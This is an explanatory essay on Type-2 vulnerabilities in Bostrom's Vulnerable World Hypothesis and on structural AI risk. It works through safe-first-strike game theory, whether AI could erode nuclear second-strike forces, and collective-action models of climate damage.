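# Type-2 Vulnerabilities in the Vulnerable World Hypothesis and Structural Risk from AI

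## The two classifications and where they came from

A Type-2 vulnerability is a situation in which a new technology endangers civilization by giving people good reason to act destructively. The term comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which classifies the ways an invention might ruin the society that made it. Structural risk is a related idea from the study of artificial intelligence (AI). It is risk that arises because a technology changes the incentives and environment of decision-makers, or because existing incentives shape how people build and use the technology. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed it in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) to supplement the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse.

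Bostrom, Dafoe and Zwetsloot were all connected to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Bostrom worked there, Dafoe directed its Center for the Governance of AI, and Zwetsloot was a research affiliate of that center. Bostrom also thanks Dafoe in his paper's acknowledgements. Bostrom wanted to know whether any invention, in any field, could bring down civilization by default, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that people making AI policy were considering too narrow a range of problems and therefore too few solutions.

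### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn a black ball so far. He attributes this to luck rather than careful technology policy.

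Bostrom's main illustration begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world where sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass would have been enough. A government could ban nuclear physics, but students would speculate about the reason for the ban until some of them worked it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Eventually someone would destroy a city, and others would do the same.

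Bostrom admits that the urn is a rough metaphor, and suggests refining it by giving the balls textures that hint at their colour or by tying some of them together with elastic bands. In a forum thread about an earlier working-paper version, *the vulnerable world hypothesis by bostrom*, one commenter objected that a white ball can lighten the balls still in the urn. For instance, a century of medical progress has lowered the risk of a human-caused pandemic. The objection has some force against anyone who reads the metaphor as proof that continued invention must end in disaster. It has less force against the hypothesis itself, which does not depend on the metaphor.

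The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits" what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He uses "technology" very broadly, to include institutional designs, organizational techniques and ideologies as well as machines. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He repeated this view in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), written with van der Merwe. Even if the hypothesis is true, civilization could still avoid devastation by changing its political order enough.

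The semi-anarchic default condition describes the present world order, which has three features. States have limited capacity for preventive policing and cannot watch and intercept people closely enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Global governance is also limited, with no reliable mechanism for solving coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives cover a wide and recognizably human range. Many actors want money, power, status, comfort or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

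Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the lack of an authority above states. Bostrom's concept also covers the limits of a state's control over individuals. Even a well-run state fails to prevent every murder, and that small gap in control would matter enormously if any murderer could destroy a city.

An event counts as "devastation" if it is at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of all people alive, or as cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom notes that 15 per cent is more than double the share of the world's population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression, and mostly recovered within a few years.

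Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the dangers of the present order would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change, such as far more surveillance or a world government, and he thinks a disaster well short of extinction could do so. He also defines a stricter version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis, on which the default outcome at some level of technology is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent blighting of its future potential. The two versions differ in more than severity. Deaths and lost output can be counted, but a permanent loss of potential might come about while the population and the economy were both growing, so whether it is "at least as bad as" the ordinary threshold is a matter of judgement.

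### Four types of vulnerability

A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk, whose discovery leads by default to devastation that nobody intended. Bostrom requires the disaster to result from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. The people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all agreed on a plan, because they misjudged the danger. His example is a physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter. He considers this extremely improbable, but serious miscalculations do happen. In 1954, American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing.

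A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The main example is the bomb of glass and metal. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. Civilization might well cope if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons, but Bostrom would see a Type-1 vulnerability if the same team could spend that year making a germ that kills billions from a single release.

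In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Two nuclear states would be in this position if either could escape retaliation by striking first. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Burning fossil fuels would be an example if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.

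The most important distinction here is between Type-1 and the two forms of Type-2. Type-1 vulnerabilities arise because destruction becomes easy, whereas Type-2 vulnerabilities arise because destructive action becomes rewarded, and they need motives that ordinary people have. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which only one in a million of the people able to do the harmful thing chooses to do it. With easy nuclear weapons and eight billion people, that would leave eight thousand bombers. But if only one driver in a million drove, cars would not warm the planet, and if only one in a million leaders able to launch a first strike would do so, the few leaders with that ability would be little cause for alarm.

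Making an action easier also changes the incentive to take it, so the line between ease and reward is somewhat blurred. But the two types still differ in whose motives are enough to cause the disaster. Type-1 requires somebody with very unusual aims, whereas under Type-2 a normal person in the same position would be tempted.

### Externalities and collective action problems

Two ideas from economics explain how normal people with normal aims can produce a result they all dislike. Suppose a thousand commuters choose each morning between driving and taking a bus along the same road. Driving is ten minutes quicker, but each car slows everyone on the road, including bus passengers, by 1.2 seconds. A commuter who drives saves almost ten minutes but delays the other 999 people by a total of about twenty minutes. That delay is an externality, a harmful effect of an action on people other than the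 one who takes it. When the effect is a chance of harm, such as the danger of a crash from a speeding driver, it is a risk externality.

If all thousand commuters reason this way, they all drive, because each saves nearly ten minutes by driving whatever the others do. Together the cars add twenty minutes to every journey, so each commuter arrives ten minutes later than if they had all taken the bus. This is a collective action problem, in which each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Nobody in the town is malicious or mistaken about the facts, and one person's decision to take the bus would hardly help. An externality can also exist without a collective action problem. If only one person in the town owned a car, driving it would still slow everyone else down, but there would be no collective action problem because that driver would gain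 nothing from an agreement to leave the car at home.

### Sorting AI risks by cause

Meanwhile, people who study AI had developed a different way of classifying risks. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from the poor design of AI systems. Brundage and colleagues (2018), in *The malicious use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed digital, physical and political threats from people who use AI maliciously. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, dividing risks into accidents and misuse had become the prevailing approach by February 2019. They define misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice, for example by faking a video to cause political disruption. Accident risk is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as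 a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. They objected that people using either perspective tend to look only at the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed, and so miss the pressures that made that step likely. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how AI changes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation affects what people do with AI.

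Later work adopted the structural category, though its meaning drifted. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a study of the European Union's AI law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks together as things that organizations need to manage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and defines systemic risks as those from widespread deployment across society and the economy. This definition is based on how far the technology has spread, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe based theirs on incentives and environment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue the wrong goals) and systemic risks, then adds "risk amplifiers", which make risks in every category more likely and more severe.

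Schemes of this kind are cause-based classifications, which sort risks by what produces the harm. Bostrom's division of Type-2 is an incentive-based classification, which sorts risks by who has reason to take the harmful action and how many such actors there are. The question is which classification better captures two AI risks that have no obvious place in the older scheme of accident and misuse. One is a development race, in which companies or states accept more danger than they would without rivals, so a resulting disaster may look like an accident. The other is gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces human participation in the economy, culture and the state step by step until people have little influence left. This could happen without a malicious user or a malfunction at any stage. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post, goes further and calls the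 large majority of existential risk from AI "structural", like climate change, which is also the model for Type-2b.

The choice of classification matters because people tend to look for remedies that suit the category. People who classify a harm as misuse think of restricting access and punishing culprits, while those who classify it as an accident think of more competent engineers and more robust systems. Bostrom's types also suggest different remedies. Preventive policing can address a Type-1 vulnerability by stopping the rare individual with a bomb. It does much less about Type-2a, where the states that would run the police have reason to strike. Bostrom argues that greater caution by one actor may not help much with Type-2a either, and would do basically nothing about Type-2b.

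Google DeepMind's safety plan shows how classifying a risk can determine whether it gets attention. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), including Dafoe, group risks of severe harm from highly capable AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, according to the kind of mitigation that would work. They define structural risks as harms from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented. They leave these risks outside the paper's scope because they often call for new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address. That is a defensible choice for a technical plan, and Shah and colleagues add that better methods of aligning models would also be useful to regulators. But if every developer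 excludes these risks for the same reason, someone else has to address them. Who should do so depends on whether the harm comes from a few powerful actors, whom a treaty might bind, or from millions of small ones.

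## How a few powerful actors come to have reason to cause mass harm

Bostrom's main example of a Type-2a vulnerability, which he calls "safe first strike", is the Cold War with a few facts about the technology changed. In this version, two governments that would both prefer peace each acquire a reason to start a nuclear war.

### The safe first strike

At the peak of their arms race in 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, more than enough to devastate civilization. Nuclear strategists widely believe that the rivalry became more stable once both sides had a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Both had it by the mid-1960s. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards hitting Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis.

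A second strike is secure only if enough weapons survive the first one, and most ways of protecting them had drawbacks. The United States briefly kept some of its bombers in the air at all times so that they could not be destroyed on the ground, but the flights were expensive and made an accidental or unauthorized attack more likely. Hardened silos protected missiles on land, but a state with enough silos to be sure of retaliating might also have enough missiles to disarm its rival, which gave the rival a new reason to fear a first strike. Submarines were the best option because strategists thought it practically impossible to destroy a whole fleet in an opening attack. The Soviet Union added road-mobile missile launchers in 1985.

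Even the submarines may have been less safe than people thought. Bostrom cites a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who claimed that for a time the United States knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were, in port or at sea. If he was right, the Soviet second strike during that period depended partly on the belief that the submarines would survive. Soviet decisions still followed from that belief, since a government can only act on what it thinks will survive.

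Bostrom's counterfactual removes these protections. Suppose a technology made missile submarines easy to track. Suppose also that nuclear weapons were more fragile, so that one explosion would destroy others over a much wider area, and that missile launches were very hard to detect, so that a state under attack could not fire its missiles before the enemy's arrived. Whichever side struck first would then survive relatively unscathed, or at least expect to, while the other side would be utterly destroyed. The attacker would still suffer from fallout and a worldwide depression. Bostrom notes that war planners of the time largely ignored the possibility of a nuclear winter. Nuclear weapons would be as hard to build as in the real world, and only large states would have them, but each of those states would have a strong reason to strike first.

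### A two-state game

A small example shows how strong that reason is. Two states must each decide whether to wait or strike. The table gives the results for one state, and the other faces the same choices. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the losses from any war.

| Outcome for one state | Secure retaliation | Safe first strike | Safe first strike plus a gain of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
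| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It strikes, the rival waits | −90 | −10 | +5 |
| It waits, the rival strikes | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Both strike | −95 | −60 | −60 |
| Striking pays if the rival's chance of striking is above | about 95% | 20% | any level |

Let q be the probability that the rival strikes. Waiting has a payoff of 0 if the rival waits and −100 if it strikes, so the expected payoff of waiting is −100q. With secure retaliation, the expected payoff of striking is −90(1 − q) − 95q, or −90 − 5q. This is better than −100q only if q is greater than 90/95, or about 95 per cent, so a state would have reason to strike first only if it were almost certain that its rival would attack.

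With a safe first strike, striking is worth −10(1 − q) − 60q, or −10 − 50q. This is better than waiting once q exceeds 20 per cent. Both governments are still better off at peace and neither has become more aggressive, but a level of suspicion that would have been harmless before is now enough to start a war.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research organization, analysed the choice this way near the start of the missile age. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) called the threshold the "critical risk". It equals the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first, with both losses measured against peace. Ellsberg gave striking the same value whatever the rival did, so his formula would put the two thresholds above at 90 and 10 per cent instead of 95 and 20. He stressed that deterrence can fail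 even when peace is much better than a successful first strike, if a government thinks the other side is likely enough to attack.

Ellsberg's analysis also shows how a weapon meant to deter an attack can encourage one. He considered a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A well-planned Soviet attack would destroy most of them, so they would do little to make a Soviet first strike less attractive. But they would do great damage if the United States struck first. This would make waiting more dangerous for the Soviet Union, lowering its critical risk, and give it more reason to expect an American attack. Submarines would raise the Soviet critical risk because they could retaliate without making an American first strike much more effective.

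### How fear feeds on itself

So far the rival's chance of striking has been a fixed number, but it depends on the rival's own fears. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked on nuclear strategy, asked whether a modest initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side's fear increased the other's. He wanted to know whether this could happen to two rational players who understood their predicament.

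The safe-first-strike numbers show one way this can happen. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival will strike regardless, perhaps because it misreads a false alarm. An ordinary government with a threshold of 20 per cent would wait. Suppose there is also a 15 per cent chance that the rival is a nervous government, which expects to lose only 4 instead of 10 from a successful first strike. Its threshold is about 9 per cent, so the 10 per cent danger is enough to make it strike. That raises the total chance of an attack to 25 per cent, which is above the ordinary government's threshold, so the ordinary government strikes too. War is now certain, even though there is a better than even chance that both governments are ordinary and would have waited if the nervous type did not exist.

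If retaliation is secure, the process never begins, because a 10 per cent danger is far below the threshold at which either kind of government would attack. Ellsberg suggested more generally that Schelling's interaction matters most when both sides' critical risks are low. A technology that weakens second-strike forces therefore lowers the level of fear at which a state will attack and also makes small fears more likely to grow.

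### Fear and gain

In this example the only reason to strike is fear. Bostrom thinks this is also the main attraction of a nuclear first strike in the real world, but he imagines a case where aggression brings a benefit as well. New manufacturing or energy technology might make physical resources more valuable, or population growth might make farmland vital again. An attacker might also find it easier to coerce other countries after showing that it was willing to use nuclear weapons. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether modern economies have made conquest much less profitable and so contributed to peace. If they have, a technology that made conquest profitable again could remove one cause of that peace.

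The last column of the table adds a gain of 15 for a state that strikes while its rival waits. Striking now yields +5 if the rival waits, compared with 0 for waiting, and −60 if the rival strikes, compared with −100 for waiting. Striking is better in both cases, so the state no longer needs to guess what its rival will do. If both states reason this way, both strike and each loses 60, although neither would have lost anything if both had waited.

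If fear is the only reason two states have to strike, they face what game theorists call an assurance problem, in which each prefers to wait as long as it trusts the other to wait. If they also stand to gain from striking, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by striking even if it fully trusts the other to wait. This is the same collective action problem that the commuters face, but with only two actors.

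Reassurance can solve an assurance problem but not a prisoner's dilemma. If two frightened governments could inspect each other's forces and see that neither was preparing to attack, they could both wait. The same inspections would not deter two governments that wanted what they could gain by attacking, and might show each that the other was an easy target. Their payoffs would have to change. With the numbers above, a guaranteed penalty of more than 5 for attacking would make waiting the better choice against a rival trusted not to attack. The penalty would not remove the fear of being attacked, so the states would still need reassurance.

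Secure retaliation helps with both problems. If the gain of 15 is added to the first column, a successful first strike still leaves the attacker with a net loss of 75, and the threshold falls only from about 95 to about 94 per cent. This is a reason to care about second-strike forces even if governments act out of greed as well as fear.

Schelling (1960), in *The strategy of conflict*, warned that considering surprise attack can reverse the usual answer on how many missiles each side should have. Suppose a state needs ten surviving missiles to deter an attack. If it has 20, an attacker can disarm it by destroying just over half of them, but if it has 200, the attacker must destroy more than 95 per cent. A treaty that cut both sides from 200 to 20 would limit the damage from a war but could make a first strike more tempting.

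### Castle Bravissimo and risk externalities

The actor in a Type-2a vulnerability need not intend any destruction. Bostrom's example, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo", draws on a real worry from 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered further calculations, which indicated that this would not happen. The first nuclear test in 1945 confirmed them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if scientists had been as wrong about the atmosphere as they later were about the Castle Bravo test.

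In the Type-2a version of Bostrom's scenario, scientists know from careful calculation that a bomb test has a 1 per cent chance of ending all life on Earth, and that settling the question would take ten more years of study. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted the whole world to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project and that Hitler would not stop because of a 1 per cent risk. Bostrom thinks they might have decided to run the test.

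Some invented numbers show why testing could be a reasonable decision for the leaders and a terrible one for everyone else. Suppose they value the end of the world at −10,000 and a German nuclear monopoly at −400. Testing now has an expected value of −100, because it carries a 1 per cent chance of ending the world. Waiting has a value of 0 if Germany also waits. If Germany goes ahead, the world runs the same 1 per cent risk and will very probably have to live with the monopoly as well, so the expected value of waiting is nearly −500. Testing is therefore the better choice for the leaders if the chance that Germany goes ahead is more than about 20 per cent. They face an assurance problem much like the one between the two nuclear states, except that acting will probably do no harm.

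If the atmosphere did ignite, the disaster would belong under Type-2a, because its cause would be the rivalry between actors who would have agreed to wait if they had been able to coordinate. It would still resemble a Type-0 accident in that nobody wanted it.

The test creates a risk externality, because the people running it choose the 1 per cent risk and get the military benefit, while the rest of the world bears the risk and has no say. A government that cared mostly about its own citizens would count only a small part of the expected harm. Competition makes this worse, since each government can tell itself, perhaps correctly, that a rival would have imposed the same risk anyway. Bostrom suggests in a note that a race to develop superintelligent machines could put developers in this position.

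According to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, Werner Heisenberg may have discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, and the possibility may have further reduced Hitler's interest in the bomb. If so, the rival that the Manhattan Project's leaders feared was more cautious about this risk than they would have assumed. They had no way of knowing that, and in an assurance problem a wrong belief about a rival can be as dangerous as a hostile rival.

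### Whether AI could weaken second-strike forces

Bostrom, like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, pointed to a possible present-day Type-2a danger in which AI helps states find each other's hidden nuclear weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe explained that better collection and processing of data could let a state track, and perhaps destroy, missiles, submarines and command systems that were previously secure. Even a state with defensive aims would then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. AI would have made war more likely even if no AI systems were used in it. They added that it "remains to be seen" how plausible the scenario is. Bostrom was less tentative, and wrote that AI and other advances were already threatening to undermine deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals.

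Bostrom drew on the work of two political scientists, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. Counterforce means attacks on an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, describes three ways to protect an arsenal: hardening it, hiding it and having plenty of spares. Accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, better sensors are making weapons harder to hide, and arms reductions since the Cold War have left fewer spares.

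Their clearest evidence concerns accuracy. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, aiming two at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 silos intact in 1985 and about 2 in 2017. Even with the 2017 accuracy, the chance of destroying all 200 would be only about 13 per cent. Using three warheads per silo would raise it to about 82 per cent.

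Physicists who replied to Lieber and Press mostly accepted the point about silos and doubted the rest. In a letter to a physics newsletter, Saperstein objected that Lieber and Press had shown no serious threat to missile submarines, which could still deliver a devastating retaliation. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT wrote in the same exchange that only the United States and Russia keep a significant share of their weapons in silos. They also complained that Lieber and Press had listed improvements in finding weapons without comparing them with improvements that help hide weapons, such as decoys, jamming and anti-satellite weapons.

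Lieber and Press answered in March 2018 that the United States had trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War, and that new submarines would have to evade the sensors of the next 30 to 40 years. They added that many states store mobile missiles and aircraft in hardened shelters, so accuracy matters for attacking more than silos. But they agreed that countermeasures can work, and concluded that rich countries will find it easier to keep their forces secure than poor ones. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that secure retaliation is ending in general.

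The argument therefore depends heavily on submarines. Stefanick (2025) concludes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, so they stay near home, where aircraft, ships and mines can threaten anyone who comes looking for them. Stefanick expects new sensors and underwater drones to help the defender more than the attacker, because they are easier to install and maintain in nearby waters than across a distant ocean. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to search with. It had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

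He is sceptical that AI can solve the problem by combining data from many sensors. An algorithm can only extract information that the data contain, and the ocean is noisy even before an enemy adds jamming and decoys. This argument should hold for longer than one based on the weaknesses of current AI models, though it applies less to entirely new kinds of sensor. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) looked further ahead, to the 2050s, and warned that the task of keeping missile submarines hidden might become "insuperable". The two forecasts are partly about different periods. Cote (2019) also points out that whether submarines can stay hidden depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where.

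Submarines are not an attacker's only obstacle. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed three ways to defeat a second strike. A state could destroy all the enemy's weapons at once, disable the communications that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to help with all three but probably not to be decisive in any.

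AI looks most useful against mobile launchers on land. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and pattern-recognition software could greatly narrow the area where a launcher might be. An attacker would then need far fewer warheads to cover that area. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, decoys and faster driving. As *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains, an attacker who finds a launcher must still pass on its location and deliver a weapon, and the launcher may have moved by the time the weapon arrives.

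Winter-Levy and Lalwani's strongest argument is that a president would find it hard to be confident that an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces would succeed. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could ruin the attack. Nobody can rehearse a strike on every submarine, launcher and silo, so a president would have to trust an untested system with the survival of the country. Destroying the enemy's command system might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters that may contain orders to retaliate if the government no longer exists.

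They are less confident about a very fast advance in AI, which might create temporary "windows of vulnerability" if one state's abilities improved faster than its rivals could adapt. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, takes this danger more seriously and argues that a large lead in AI could make retaliation uncertain. The disagreement is largely about how big the lead could be and how long it would last, which evidence about present submarines cannot settle.

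Winter-Levy observes that rivals would see millions of new sensors in the ocean but might not notice an advance in how a state processes intelligence. In the two-state game, a secret lead would cause less fear than a known one, because a rival that still felt safe would have little reason to strike. The leading state would know this, so to strike first it would need a motive other than fear of being attacked, such as a gain from attacking or a worry that its lead would soon disappear.

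An attack also does not have to be perfect to change the incentives. Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute between those who think any nuclear retaliation would be unacceptable and those who see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. American policy has long favoured the second view. Suppose that better tracking reduced a country's loss from striking first from 90 to 50, and its loss when both sides strike from 95 to 80. The threshold in the game would fall from about 95 per cent to about 71. A first strike would still be far from safe, but the situation would be significantly less stable, even though neither side could disarm the other.

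The states most worried about their arsenals might then make matters worse by trying to protect them. They could build more warheads, drive launchers around faster or let junior commanders decide when to fire. Winter-Levy warns that such measures can preserve a second strike while making accidents more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly expects states with less confidence in their second strike to take more dangerous risks with AI in their own nuclear systems. A rival has to count accidental launches when it estimates its chance of being attacked, so each of these precautions could bring it closer to the point where striking first seems safer.

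## How many small harms add up to a catastrophe

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many small harms together devastate civilization. Nobody has the power to do this with a single decision, unlike in the safe first strike, where one government could.

### Worse global warming

Bostrom illustrates this by imagining a world where climate change is far more dangerous. When he wrote, typical forecasts were for 3 to 4.5°C of warming between 2000 and 2100 if governments took no significant action. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the same emissions might have caused warming of 15 or 20°C.

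Bostrom also imagines that fossil fuels could have been more abundant and cheaper to extract, and clean energy more expensive, so people would have burned more fuel. Greenhouse gases could have built up for years with little visible effect before temperatures suddenly rose, so people would have done most of the damage before they had much reason to stop. We may also have to assume that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, would not work.

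None of these changes gives any one person the power to do much harm. The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports a United Nations Environment Programme estimate that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at current levels raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. That is about 2.5 trillionths of a degree per person per year, averaged over eight billion people. If the climate were six times as sensitive, the figure would be 15 trillionths. Someone who gave up fossil fuels would still face almost the same catastrophe.

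A climate that sensitive is hard to reconcile with the history of life. Bostrom notes that carbon dioxide levels in the Cambrian period were about ten times today's, which in such a climate would presumably have disrupted the evolution of complex life. He therefore suggests a less remote example, in which industry finds far more uses for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that are also very potent greenhouse gases, and their effect on the climate is severe but slow to appear. This example avoids the problem because CFCs hardly existed before people began to make them.

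### The fraction-of-income model

Bostrom also gives a more abstract model. Almost everyone can take some action that saves them a fraction X of their annual income, and if half the world's population takes it, the combined harm devastates civilization. If X were zero, few people would bother, but more people take the action as X rises. He guesses that a small X, perhaps less than 1 per cent, would tempt at least half of the population.

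He bases this guess on how little most people give to global charity. Someone who will not give up 1 per cent of their income to help strangers may not forgo a saving of 1 per cent to protect them either. He admits that people might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than they would to do good. But one person's restraint in this model almost never changes the outcome, unlike a donation, which helps somebody. The guess is rough, but the argument could still hold if it were far off, because technologies like cars and electricity are worth far more than a few per cent of income to the people who use them.

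Making people more altruistic would help less than one might expect. Suppose half of people would take a harmful action if it saved them 1 per cent of their income, and doubling their altruism raised that threshold to 2 per cent. This would prevent a catastrophe only if the action saved between 1 and 2 per cent. If it saved less, most people would have abstained anyway, and if it saved more, most would still act.

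The width of this band depends on how large the savings from dangerous technologies tend to be. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100 per cent of income, a third of the possible cases would already be safe, and doubling altruism would make only another tenth safe. Bostrom also sees a possible indirect benefit, since slightly kinder people might cooperate more in general and so support stronger institutions.

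### The incentive in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the world's eight billion people earns $10,000 a year. The harmful action gains the person who takes it $100 and does $300 of damage, spread evenly over everyone. That person's own share of the damage is about four millionths of a cent, so acting is better for them whatever anyone else does. But if everyone acts, each person gains $100 and suffers $300 of damage, which leaves them $200, or 2 per cent of their income, worse off than if nobody had acted. Someone who abstains while everyone else acts loses the full $300.

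As long as fewer than a third of the population acts, those who do are better off than if nobody did, because each suffers less than $100 of damage. A harmful practice can therefore seem successful to its adopters until it becomes common.

A loss of 2 per cent is far from devastation. If each action did $6,000 of damage instead of $300, the person's own share of it would still be less than a ten-thousandth of a cent, so the incentive to act would hardly change. But if everyone acted, each person would lose 59 per cent of their income, which would meet the threshold for civilizational devastation if it lasted more than a decade.

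These selfish people would still vote for an enforced ban, since it would cost each of them $100 and spare them a much larger loss. The ban would not need to be perfect. Bostrom points out that, with global warming, emissions take time to reach dangerous levels, so a state can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape.

The harder problem is getting enough governments to adopt the ban. A government that cared only about its own citizens would ban the $300 action only if they made up more than a third of the world's population, because otherwise they would bear no more than $100 of the damage from each action. It would ban the $6,000 action if they made up more than a sixtieth, or about 133 million people. Only about ten countries are that large. Larger harms give big states a selfish reason to act, although smaller states would still prefer to free-ride. This makes the worst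 Type-2b cases somewhat less worrying, provided that governments recognize the harm in time, which they might not do if the damage took long to appear.

### Smooth damage and thresholds

In this illustration every action does a little harm. The fraction-of-income model instead has a threshold, and the catastrophe happens once half the population has acted. One person's choice decides the outcome only if exactly one fewer than four billion other people act. The chance of this is about 1 in 110,000 if each of the others acts independently with a probability of 50 per cent, and practically zero if that probability is 51 per cent.

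Suppose the catastrophe would cost each person 60 per cent of their income for ten years, or six years' income in total. A selfish person would give up a saving of 1 per cent of one year's income only if their choice had more than a 1 in 600 chance of deciding whether the catastrophe happens, and the actual chance is always far smaller.

Whether an unselfish person should act depends on what they expect others to do. Someone who had no idea how many people would act might put their chance of being decisive at 1 in 8 billion. Since eight billion people would suffer, the expected harm from acting would be about six years' income, far more than the saving. But someone who was sure that most people would act anyway would expect their own restraint to achieve nothing. So when everyone else is selfish, a generous person may do no good if there is a threshold, though they would do some if damage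 rose smoothly with the number of people who act. However, a threshold allows an agreement to succeed even if many people break it, as long as the total who act stays safely below half.

The saving in these examples is the same however many people act, but this need not be true of every Type-2b vulnerability. Bostrom describes a "runaway mob" that kills anyone it meets who refuses to join. Refusing becomes more dangerous as the mob grows. Police would have to intervene early, while refusing was still fairly safe, and he thinks better surveillance might matter more here than for global warming.

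### Climate policy as a test

In real climate change, each fraction of a degree of warming does more harm and also raises the chance of crossing thresholds for irreversible changes to ice sheets, ocean circulation and coral reefs. The model predicts that people and governments will cut emissions by less than is in their collective interest.

Current figures fit this prediction. The Mail & Guardian reports that UNEP put global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Keeping the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible would require cutting emissions from their 2025 level by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. If countries kept all their latest pledges, emissions would fall by only 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. Current policies could lead to warming of 2.8°C by 2100, and keeping the pledges would reduce this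 only to 2.6°C.

Total emissions were roughly flat in 2025, but this is weak evidence of progress. Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) reports that fossil fuel emissions rose slightly, while land-use emissions fell, partly because wildfires released less.

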